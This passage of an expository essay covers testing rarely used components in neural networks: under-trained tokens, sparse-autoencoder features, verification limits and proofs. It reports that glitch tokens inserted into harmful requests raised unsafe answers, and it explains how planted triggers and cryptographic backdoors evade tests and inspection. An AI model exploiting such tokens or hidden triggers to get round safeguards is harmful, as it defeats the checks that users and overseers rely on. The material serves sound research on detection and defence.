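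- **Missed activations:** among inputs that need the feature, the share on which the component stays off.
- **False activations:** among inputs that don't need it, the share on which the component is active.
- **Conditional error:** among inputs that need the feature, the share that the network gets wrong.

Here is such a report for an invented network that reads weather reports and names the main event in each:

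| Feature | Reports that need it (%) | Activation frequency (%) | Missed activations (%) | False activations (%) | Conditional error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 60 | 60.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Wind | 30 | 30.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Fog | 9 | 9.0 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Hail | 0.9 | 0.96 | 4 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Tornado | 0.1 | 0.11 | 85 | 0.1 | 90 |

The mean error is 1.65 percent when each feature is weighted by how many reports need it, while the plain mean of the last column is 21.2 percent. Completely repairing the tornado feature would lower the weighted mean only to 1.56 percent, but would lower the plain mean to 3.2 percent. Doubling the error on rain would raise the weighted mean to 2.25 percent and barely change the plain mean.

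The tornado component misses 85 percent of the tornadoes, and about 87 percent of its activations are false, even though its activation frequency of 0.11 percent nearly matches the 0.1 percent of reports that need the feature. When a feature is rare, even a tiny rate of false activations can produce more false activations than true ones. The hail row shows a different fault. The component is active on 96 percent of hail reports, yet the network gets 10 percent of them wrong, so most of those errors must come from something other than a missed activation.

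The plain mean has its own weakness: it depends on how finely the tester divides the list. If the tester split rain into ten kinds, each with an error of 1 percent, the plain mean would fall from 21.2 to 8.2 percent without any change to the network. The list is more useful than either mean, and it includes the error rates that a defender of the average needs for the expected-loss formula. The two camps disagree mainly about whether to measure the error of a part that hardly anyone uses.

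### Vocabulary tokens

To fill in such a table, the tester needs a complete list of components, and researchers disagree about whether features are the right units for that list. But one part of a language model has a known list of components. The model reads text as tokens, and a table holds a row of learned numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the model's vocabulary. Like an entry in the Pentium's table, a row matters only when an input uses it.

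Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. If a string is common in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text, it gets a row in the embedding table that training hardly changes. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some models behave strangely. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such under-trained tokens without seeing the training data.

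Many models have one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for predicting them. If a token never appears in training, nothing in the text pulls on its row in the reading table, and weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks unused numbers, usually brings it close to zero. A very short row is therefore suspicious. In models that use the same table for both jobs, every training step pushes down the predictions of all the absent tokens together, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take the average *u* of some rows that they know to be unused, and give each token's row *E* the score

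$$1 - \frac{E \cdot u}{\|E\|\,\|u\|}$$

A low score means that the token's row points the same way as the unused ones.

They then tested the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens in each model, with prompts designed to make repeating a token easy. They counted a token as under-trained only if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent every time.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
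|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Typically, between 0.1 and 1 percent of the tokens in a vocabulary were severely under-trained. GPT-NeoX did well, probably because its developers built the vocabulary from the same text they trained the model on. GPT-J reused GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it had three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL.

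To check the shortcut, Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of another model, OLMo, and confirmed that 191 were under-trained. The 2 percent of tokens that looked most suspicious when they inspected the table included 175 of these, so testing only that 2 percent was enough to find over 90 percent of the broken entries. They also found tokens that no text can produce, including more than 1,400 emoji in Cohere's Command R models. Like the 11 harmless gaps in the Pentium's table, these tokens can't cause an error on ordinary text.

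These faults can have arbitrary origins. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, got several long tokens in its vocabulary from a single document that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applied Land and Bartolo's software to a smaller StarCoder2 model and found that 44 percent of its under-trained tokens were variable names or pieces of them. In two other code models with larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

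Newer models still have the problem. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as faulty if the model failed any of the three tasks, and between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of tokens were faulty.

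Tang and colleagues used a stricter test than earlier work, so their higher failure rate doesn't mean that vocabularies have got ten times worse. Between 15 and 29 percent of the faulty tokens failed only the counting task. With repetition alone, the failure rate would have been about 7 to 10 percent. That figure still isn't comparable with the earlier counts, because Tang and colleagues accepted only an exact copy on one attempt and included tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out. The stricter test gives 11,733 failures for Llama 3.1 8B, against Land and Bartolo's 556 for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. A conditional error depends on the test, so a per-feature report has to state exactly what the network was supposed to do.

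These faults also cause errors outside the test. When asked about the faulty token "fortawesome", the name behind a popular icon library, a model described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 faulty tokens from each of five models and used them in questions, copying tasks and code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens. The researchers also inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of them. After repair, the figure fell to 6.1 percent.

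### Repairing one token can break another

The obvious repair is to stop the tokenizer from producing a faulty token, so that the model reads the same text as two or more shorter tokens. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules for all the faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, they fixed 40.7 percent of those tokens but broke 6.5 percent of the far more numerous working tokens, so the total number of faulty tokens rose. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the faulty token "rastructure". Without the merge rule for "rastructure", it could no longer build the whole word, and the model failed on the three fragments it received instead.

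Adams's figures pointed to the same danger at IBM, where new faults could cancel the benefit of fixing rare ones. Here, testing every component also provided a way to avoid it. GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer has finished, it replaces a faulty token with a combination of shorter tokens that has passed separate tests. It fixed an average of 85.1 percent of the faulty tokens. It broke no working token in the test, because text without a faulty token reaches the model unchanged. But it can't fix 5 percent of Qwen3.8's faulty tokens, which were single bytes or other short units that can't be split into working pieces.

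### Rare features that disappear in a paraphrase

Most of a network's components aren't already listed the way tokens are in the vocabulary. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to produce a list of features, and they usually judge the autoencoder by how accurately those features rebuild the network's activations on average. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this average accuracy can improve while the rare features become less reliable.

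The researchers studied TopK sparse autoencoders, which score every feature on each input and keep only the *k* highest. They paraphrased texts on which a feature was active and measured how often it was still active, a share they call the feature's sensitivity. If the feature should still be active on the paraphrases, its sensitivity is 100 percent minus the percentage of activations missed.

In GPT-2, with a dictionary of 12,288 features and *k* set to 128, common features stayed active 95.6 percent of the time and rare ones 58.5 percent. Across three dictionary sizes, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare features from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. But in the largest dictionary, the same change cut the average error in rebuilding the activations by about a third. Dictionary size made little difference.

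The cutoff causes this. A larger *k* lets in more weak features with similar scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last place within the cutoff. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved it to 155th, so it disappeared. Features closest to the cutoff vanished 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it.

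Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps a text's active features ranked above the closest competing features when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 46.7 to 55.5 percent and hardly changed the average error. It helped less in a Qwen model, where the sensitivity of rare features was already 92.9 percent, and didn't help in a Gemma model.

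These numbers describe faults in the autoencoder, which aren't necessarily faults in GPT-2. GPT-2 may process the paraphrase correctly even when the autoencoder fails to register a feature. Some features may also track the wording itself, in which case they should switch off when the wording changes. "Rare" here means active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs. Huang and colleagues left rarer features out of these averages because those features had too few examples, so the study doesn't cover a feature that is active on only one input in 10,000.

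### Writing inputs for a rare component

To test a component, testers need inputs that use it. They can search a large collection of text, but it may contain few examples for the most rarely used components. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained a language model to write the inputs instead, in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (November 2026). The model receives a direction in the activations of Qwen3.6-27B and writes text meant to produce activations in that direction. Running the text through Qwen shows whether it does, so nobody has to judge it by eye.

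The method activated 89 percent of 512 features from a sparse autoencoder when given eight attempts at each. Most of the failures were in the rarest quarter of features, where it activated 62 percent, compared with 97 or 98 percent in each of the other quarters. In a larger sample of 1,998 features, it activated 42 percent of the rarest tenth, 74 percent of the next tenth, and between 91 and 98 percent of every tenth above that.

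How much the failures are concentrated in rare features seems to depend on how finely the dictionary divides the activations. In a dictionary about 15 times larger, with 2 million features, eight attempts activated 18 percent of the rarest quarter of features, 33 and 52 percent of the middle two quarters, and 79 percent of the most common quarter. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary's features are harder to activate because they are narrower, but they haven't tested this.

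Rarity also explains only part of the method's failures. In the larger sample, it failed on 57 percent of features that depend on the position of a space or line break and 40 percent of those that depend on formatted digits, but on fewer than 2 percent of those about a topic. Real examples of the missed features were also available, since half of these features were active at least 2,760 times in a collection of 60.8 million tokens, or about once in 22,000 tokens. When another language model was given 16 real passages in which a feature was active, it wrote text that activated 84.5 percent of the rarest quarter. For many of these features, a tester would do better to start from real examples.

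Extra training on the failures made the model worse. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained it on real text that activated the features it had missed. In the larger sample, the model learned to activate 26 of those features but lost the ability to activate 304 others. In a related run, mixing in features it already handled reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them.

Testing a component also takes more than activating it, because the tester has to know what the network should do with the input. Neuron coverage left this out. The correct behavior is easy to state for a tornado feature, but it may be unclear for a feature that responds to the third line break in a table.

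The method did worst on deliberately hidden components. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 secret triggers in copies of Qwen. Each trigger made the copy produce certain words. The researchers then gave their method the direction that detects each trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary word, such as "lighthouse", up to 69 percent of the texts the method wrote contained it. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of 512 texts contained the right code, although about a quarter contained numbers. A tester who suspected a three-digit code could try all 1,000, but trying every 20-digit code would be infeasible.

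## The case for proof, and the limits of testing behind it

Most systems accept far more possible inputs than there are 20-digit codes, so nobody can test them all. For this reason, people who hold the fifth view don't believe that any feasible number of passed tests can show that a very rare fault is absent. They agree that tests find faults, but to rule one out they want a mathematical proof that covers every permitted input.

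### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of inputs and a tester runs *n* independent random tests. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of *p*, a clean record rules out that value with 95 percent confidence. The largest value that remains possible satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

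The rule of three says that after *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a common requirement that flight software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought engineers could rarely afford more than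 ten.

Predicting a program's reliability from how fast it improves as programmers fix it still requires far too much testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix, 11 percent after its second and 0.08 percent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight requirement at ten inputs per second, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Even for the quickest of the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take 45,000 years.

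These figures depend heavily on how often a system has to act. If it handles one input a day, and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the required limit drops to 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester with no earlier opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the probability that the system runs for another *t* hours without failing is

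$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Someone who starts out confident needs less testing, but most of the assurance then comes from the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who can run a system for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will run for a million more without failing. She would have to believe this almost as firmly before the test as after it. A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, a person with no other evidence should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that still leaves a one-in-12 chance of failure.

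The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with a rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours, would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, yet also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

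Testing can still meet more modest goals. Showing that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, which a computer can often run in a day. Testing gets harder when each rarely used part must meet the requirement, as well as the whole program.

### A test budget for 10,000 components

Suppose a system has *N* components, each in use on at least a share *p* of inputs. The tester wants to catch any component whose conditional error is ε or more. A random input uses such a component and exposes its fault with probability at least *p*ε, so *n* random inputs all miss the fault with probability at most (1 − *p*ε)ⁿ. Adding this up over all *N* components gives an upper limit on the chance of missing any of them. To keep that chance below δ, the tester needs

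$$N(1-p\varepsilon)^n \le N e^{-np\varepsilon} \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{p\,\varepsilon}$$

Take 10,000 components, each in use on one input in a million, with a conditional error of 1 percent as the limit and a 5 percent chance of missing a bad one. Then

$$n = \frac{\ln(10{,}000/0.05)}{10^{-6}\times 10^{-2}} = \frac{12.2}{10^{-8}} \approx 1.2 \text{ billion}$$

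If the tester can trigger each component at will, the factor *p* disappears. Each component then needs 12.2/0.01, or about 1,220 inputs, and all 10,000 together need about 12 million.

The number of random inputs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of components. Checking one component would take about 300 million, and checking 10,000 would take only four times as many. These numbers are large because each component is rarely used. If each input uses one component, these 10,000 together serve only 1 percent of inputs, so 99 of every 100 random tests use none of them. Triggering the components deliberately avoids those tests and so needs only a hundredth as many. If the 10,000 components shared all the inputs equally, triggering would save nothing.

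Running 1.2 billion random inputs through a program may be feasible, but somebody also has to check whether each answer is right. If a person needs a minute per answer, checking the 12 million triggered tests would take about 100 working years, and checking the random ones would take about 10,000.

The random-test budget assumes that the inputs are independent and follow the operational profile, and that no component is rarer than one in a million. The tests could easily miss a fault in a rarer one. Triggered tests don't depend on how often users need each component, but their inputs must resemble those on which users will need it. For both kinds of test, the tester must recognise every failure and the system must stay the same throughout. The components don't have to fail independently, because adding up the chances of missing each fault gives a valid upper limit on the chance of missing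 at least one, however the faults are related. But the calculation treats each component separately, so it doesn't cover faults that appear only when two are used together.

Requiring zero failures can also reject components that are well within the limit. If every component had a conditional error of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, about 70 percent of them would still fail at least once in 1,220 tests each. A tester who wants to accept such components has to allow for a few failures, which requires more tests.

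### Mechanisms that no test has used

A tester who records which component each input uses can estimate the share of future inputs that will need a component no test has used. The estimate is the number of components that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

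To see why this works, take a component with frequency *p*. It appears exactly once in *n* tests with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. It never appears with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and in that case it adds *p* to the missing share. Summed over all components,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number seen once}]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\approx\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n = \mathbb{E}[\text{missing share}]$$

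If a tester runs a million random inputs on the system with 10,000 rare components, about 3,680 of those components will be used once and about 3,680 will never be used. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input needs an unused component is 3,680 divided by a million, or 0.37 percent. The true chance is the same, since each of the 3,680 unused components serves one input in a million.

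The earlier system, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, shows how much an ordinary test can miss. After 10,000 random inputs, about 7,200 of its 10,000 mechanisms would never have run, and about 18 percent of future inputs would need one of those untested mechanisms. The tester could estimate this share without knowing the frequencies, by dividing the number of mechanisms seen exactly once, roughly 1,840, by the 10,000 inputs.

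The missing share is also the most that unused mechanisms can add to the average error, even if all of them are broken. But a mechanism that worked once has hardly been tested, and the method doesn't identify which mechanisms are missing. The estimate also becomes unreliable when few mechanisms appear exactly once. If none do, it is zero, even though testing may have missed a mechanism that serves one input in 100 million.

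Without a list of components, a tester can count kinds of failure instead. If five kinds each appear exactly once in 10,000 tests, about one in every 2,000 further inputs will produce a new kind of failure.

### How a proof covers rare cases

A proof avoids these budgets because it doesn't sample. The Pentium's division method, for example, works as long as the remainder stays between −8/3 and +8/3 times the divisor *d*. Each step ends by multiplying the remainder by four, so a quotient digit is valid if subtracting the digit times *d* leaves a remainder between −2/3 and +2/3 times *d*.

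An engineer only has to check that each table entry holds a valid digit for every remainder and divisor that can lead to it, allowing for the chip's internal rounding. If every entry passes, each step keeps the remainder within the range the next step requires, so 2,048 checks cover divisions of any length. An entry that one division in billions uses gets the same check as the most frequently used entry.

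Chip makers adopted proofs like this after 1994. J Moore, Matt Kaufmann and AMD's Tom Lynch used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the division program of AMD's K5 processor rounds correctly. David Russinoff then proved the multiplication, division and square-root circuits of AMD's Athlon correct, and found faults that extensive testing had missed. At Intel, John Harrison verified division and square-root algorithms for the Itanium. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had replaced much of its usual testing with proof for the part of the Core i7 that does calculations.

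Arithmetic is unusually well suited to formal proof because an international standard defines the correct result of each basic operation, to the last bit, and engineers know what each part of the circuit is for. NASA's Johnson and Butler argue more generally in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if designers build the system to make it so. By contrast, nobody designs a neural network's weights individually.

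### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region or to find one that breaks it. Most leading verifiers do this by computing upper and lower limits on the values in each layer, one layer after another.

For example, suppose a tiny network has an input *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for −*x*, and the network adds the two. The sum is the absolute value of *x*, which never exceeds 1. But each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so a verifier that treats them separately can only prove that the sum is at most 2. If it splits the problem into positive and negative *x*, one neuron is always 0 in each half, and it can prove the correct limit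 of 1. Splitting on every neuron would be impractical in a larger network, because each split can double the number of cases, and 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual contest. The results from July 2026 appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, a program called α,β-CROWN, did as follows on six of the problem sets:

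| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Shown false | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

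When researchers first posed the collision-avoidance network problems, some took days to solve and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. An attempt at proof can also be useful when it fails. In the traffic-sign results, the verifier found a concrete counterexample for 36 of the 45 properties.

The Qwen model from the previous section has 27 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as VGG16, the largest of these networks. Size is only part of the difficulty. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models and were tiny, with two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of their 200 properties.

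The choice of regions matters even more for rarely used components. Most of the image properties cover small changes to one chosen picture. A sound proof can't miss a fault inside that region, but if none of the chosen pictures needs a certain component, every proof can succeed while that component is broken. A verifier can cover a large part of everything a network could encounter only if the network has few inputs, such as the five flight measurements used for collision avoidance.

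*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same approach to explanations of how a network works. Interpretability researchers often establish a finding on a single input, and this method is meant to prove that the finding holds throughout a region around that input. One of its techniques uses the fact that a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word, add up to 1. If two words both carry the value 1 and each has a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, limiting each weight separately would allow a combined output from 0.4 to 1.6. Because the weights must add up to 1, the output is exactly 1.

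### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is overall, rather than on particular examples, is to run it on every possible input, but this takes too long for almost any real task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether understanding a network's mechanisms can make the proof shorter.

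They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to check all of them. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, so the largest gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it is attending to.

The researchers turned this explanation into 102 different proof strategies. Each one replaces the parts of the network it doesn't explain with the worst values they could take, so that the guarantee holds even if the explanation is incomplete. Four of the strategies gave these average results:

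| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence, with no explanation | 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9 |

The second strategy takes about 4 million times less computation than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. It relies on a proof that if the network gets certain simple sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, it also gets the more varied sequences built from those numbers right. Shorter proofs lower the guarantee much more. With some simplifications it fell to 0.0003 percent, although the networks were nearly perfect.

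For a fixed proof length, the guarantee was tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely, so proof is a demanding test of interpretability. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proof to judge rival explanations of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. With their own explanation, they could compute a guarantee three times faster than by checking every input, and 45 percent of the networks were guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations.

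But these guarantees are about average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3 percent can hold even if a mechanism used on one input in a million fails every time. To prove that the mechanism fails on less than 1 percent of the inputs that use it, an average guarantee would have to put the overall error rate below one in 100 million.

The number-picking networks probably contain an example. In a typical one, the copying step worked reliably only for numbers of about 7 and above. A number below 7 is the right answer only when all four numbers in the sequence are below 7, which is true of 2,401 (7⁴) of the 16.8 million sequences. Even if the network got all of these wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.014 percentage points. Gross and colleagues could see the weakness by inspecting the copying step directly, but they could not have found it from a guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy. A proof for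 rarely used components would need a separate bound for each one.

### When the bounds are too loose

Small errors accumulate quickly in a worst-case proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. If the description is off by at most ε after one layer, and the next layer can stretch a difference by a factor of up to *K*, then

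$$\varepsilon_{\text{next}} \le K\varepsilon + \text{new error}$$

Suppose *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. The limit on the total error after ten layers is then 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer. The real errors may mostly cancel out, but without a proof that they do, the limit has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up.

The method gave useful bounds for individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron at once. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent and barely reduced the accuracy of the description. This should tighten the bounds, though they are not yet tight enough for a full model.

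Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen supplied image classifiers trained this way. One chose the right class out of ten for 83.5 percent of pictures, and α,β-CROWN proved that for 66.0 percent it would still do so if every colour value shifted by up to 2 parts in 255. The verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on 6.6 percent of the pictures. With an allowed shift of 8 parts in 255, ordinary accuracy was below 58 percent and proved accuracy was about 35 percent. Networks trained the usual way exceed 95 percent accuracy on the same pictures, so developers give up a lot of accuracy to get the guarantee.

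An easier compromise is to verify a small part that guards a large one. The sentence-classifier paper suggests using verified networks to filter what reaches a bigger language system. This works only if a small network can recognise the dangerous cases.

### Proving the wrong thing

Littlewood and Strigini had two objections to relying on proof. The proof may contain a mistake and, more seriously, it applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A specification can be precise and still leave out what matters. For example, an X-ray classifier that calls every patient healthy would pass every test of whether small changes to the image alter its answer.

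The sentence classifiers show how hard it is to specify correct behavior for language. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network takes 30 of them as input. The specification defines a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, and requires the network to give the right class everywhere in the box. But the box may contain points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The box may also leave out paraphrases that nobody generated, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

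Advocates of proof can answer that testers also need a specification to know which answers are wrong. Once someone writes it down, other people can find its gaps and a computer can repeat the proof with an improved specification. This reply is strong for division, where the standard defines the correct result in every case, but weaker for a chatbot, because people can often recognise a bad answer without being able to write a rule that covers all bad answers.

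Mistakes in the proofs are also a problem. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed verifier in the main track and one from the winner. On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. That problem set offers little chance of catching a false proof, because its creators had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, which can change the answer in a borderline case.

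The usual remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. The contest's organisers hope to require this eventually. Checking the proof would protect against faults in the verifier, but not against a bad specification.

### Faults that cryptography can hide

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone who trains a network for a customer can hide a fault that no practical test will find. Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered network checks whether slight details of the input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the network changes its answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two networks differ would mean forging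 a signature. Cryptographers believe that is infeasible, so the 1.2 billion random tests would be useless against such a fault.

An inspector who could read the weights might notice the machinery for checking signatures. The second method hides the fault even from that inspector. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker chooses those numbers so that they look random to anyone without the key. If a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient program can tell whether the network contains the fault, even when given the complete network and its training data.

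The theorem limits proof as well as testing. A fast verifier that certified the honest networks of this kind as safe and never certified a tampered one could tell the two apart, which contradicts the theorem. So any fast verifier that has only the network and its training data, and never makes a false claim, must also fail to certify nearly all of the honest networks.

However, the theorem requires an attacker. It shows that undetectable faults can exist but gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces them. Intel's missing table entries could be seen with a good enough microscope. Besides the finished network, a customer can also ask for evidence that the developer followed an agreed training procedure and drew the random numbers fairly.

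Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss a defence that doesn't require finding the fault. The user runs the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and combines the answers. This can disrupt a trigger that depends on tiny details, but it makes the network somewhat less accurate. It would not repair an ordinary broken component, which fails on unaltered inputs that need it and would usually still fail with slight noise added.

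## Is the error spread evenly or concentrated in a few mechanisms?

The five views on testing partly reflect different assumptions about where a system's errors are. Suppose two networks each get 1 percent of inputs wrong. In the first, every mechanism fails on 1 percent of the inputs that need it. In the second, mechanisms that never fail handle 99 percent of inputs, and mechanisms that always fail handle the rest. The 1 percent average is the failure rate of every mechanism in the first network, but of no mechanism in the second.

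A low average error limits how often the bad mechanisms can be used. If the average error is *E*, mechanisms with a conditional error of at least ε can together handle at most a share *E*/ε of inputs. With an average error of 1 percent, mechanisms that fail at least half the time can handle at most 2 percent of inputs, but that 2 percent may still involve many mechanisms. In the system whose 10,000 mechanisms have frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the rarest 1,780 or so together handle 2 percent of inputs.

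Which kind of network a developer gets depends partly on how training penalises errors.

### Dropping features or sharing neurons

In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Linda and a co-author compared two ways for a network to store more features than it has neurons. The network has *T* features and *D* neurons, and it calculates each output as a weighted sum of its neurons. One feature is active at a time, and all are equally common. The network should output 1 for the active feature and 0 for every other. Training penalises the squared error, which is the squared difference between each output and its correct value, summed over all outputs.

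The network can give *D* features a neuron each and drop the rest. It then makes no error on the features it kept. When a dropped feature is active, it outputs 0 where it should output 1, for a squared error of 1. The average loss is the share of features it dropped:

$$\text{loss from dropping} = \frac{T-D}{T} = 1 - \frac{D}{T}$$

Or it can keep every feature and make *m* = *T*/*D* of them share each neuron. It can't distinguish the features on one neuron, so it gives them all the same output *a*. One of those outputs should be 1 and the other *m* − 1 should be 0, so the loss is

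$$(1-a)^2 + (m-1)\,a^2$$

This is smallest when *a* = 1/*m*, where it equals

$$\frac{(m-1)^2}{m^2} + \frac{m-1}{m^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{m} = 1 - \frac{D}{T}$$

With 100 features and 50 neurons, both networks have a loss of 0.5, although one has dropped half its features and the other handles all 100 equally.

Raising the errors to a different power breaks the tie. Dropping produces an error of 1 half the time, and 1 to any power is still 1. Sharing produces two errors of 1/2 every time, and these shrink as the exponent rises:

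| Exponent | Loss from dropping 50 features | Loss from sharing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

A higher exponent makes the largest errors account for more of the loss, so training comes closer to the second view, which scores a system by its worst cases.

Spreading the error evenly isn't necessarily better for the user. Suppose someone needs to know which feature is active. Both networks are right half the time, but the first is always right about 50 features and never right about the other 50, while the second has to guess between two features every time.

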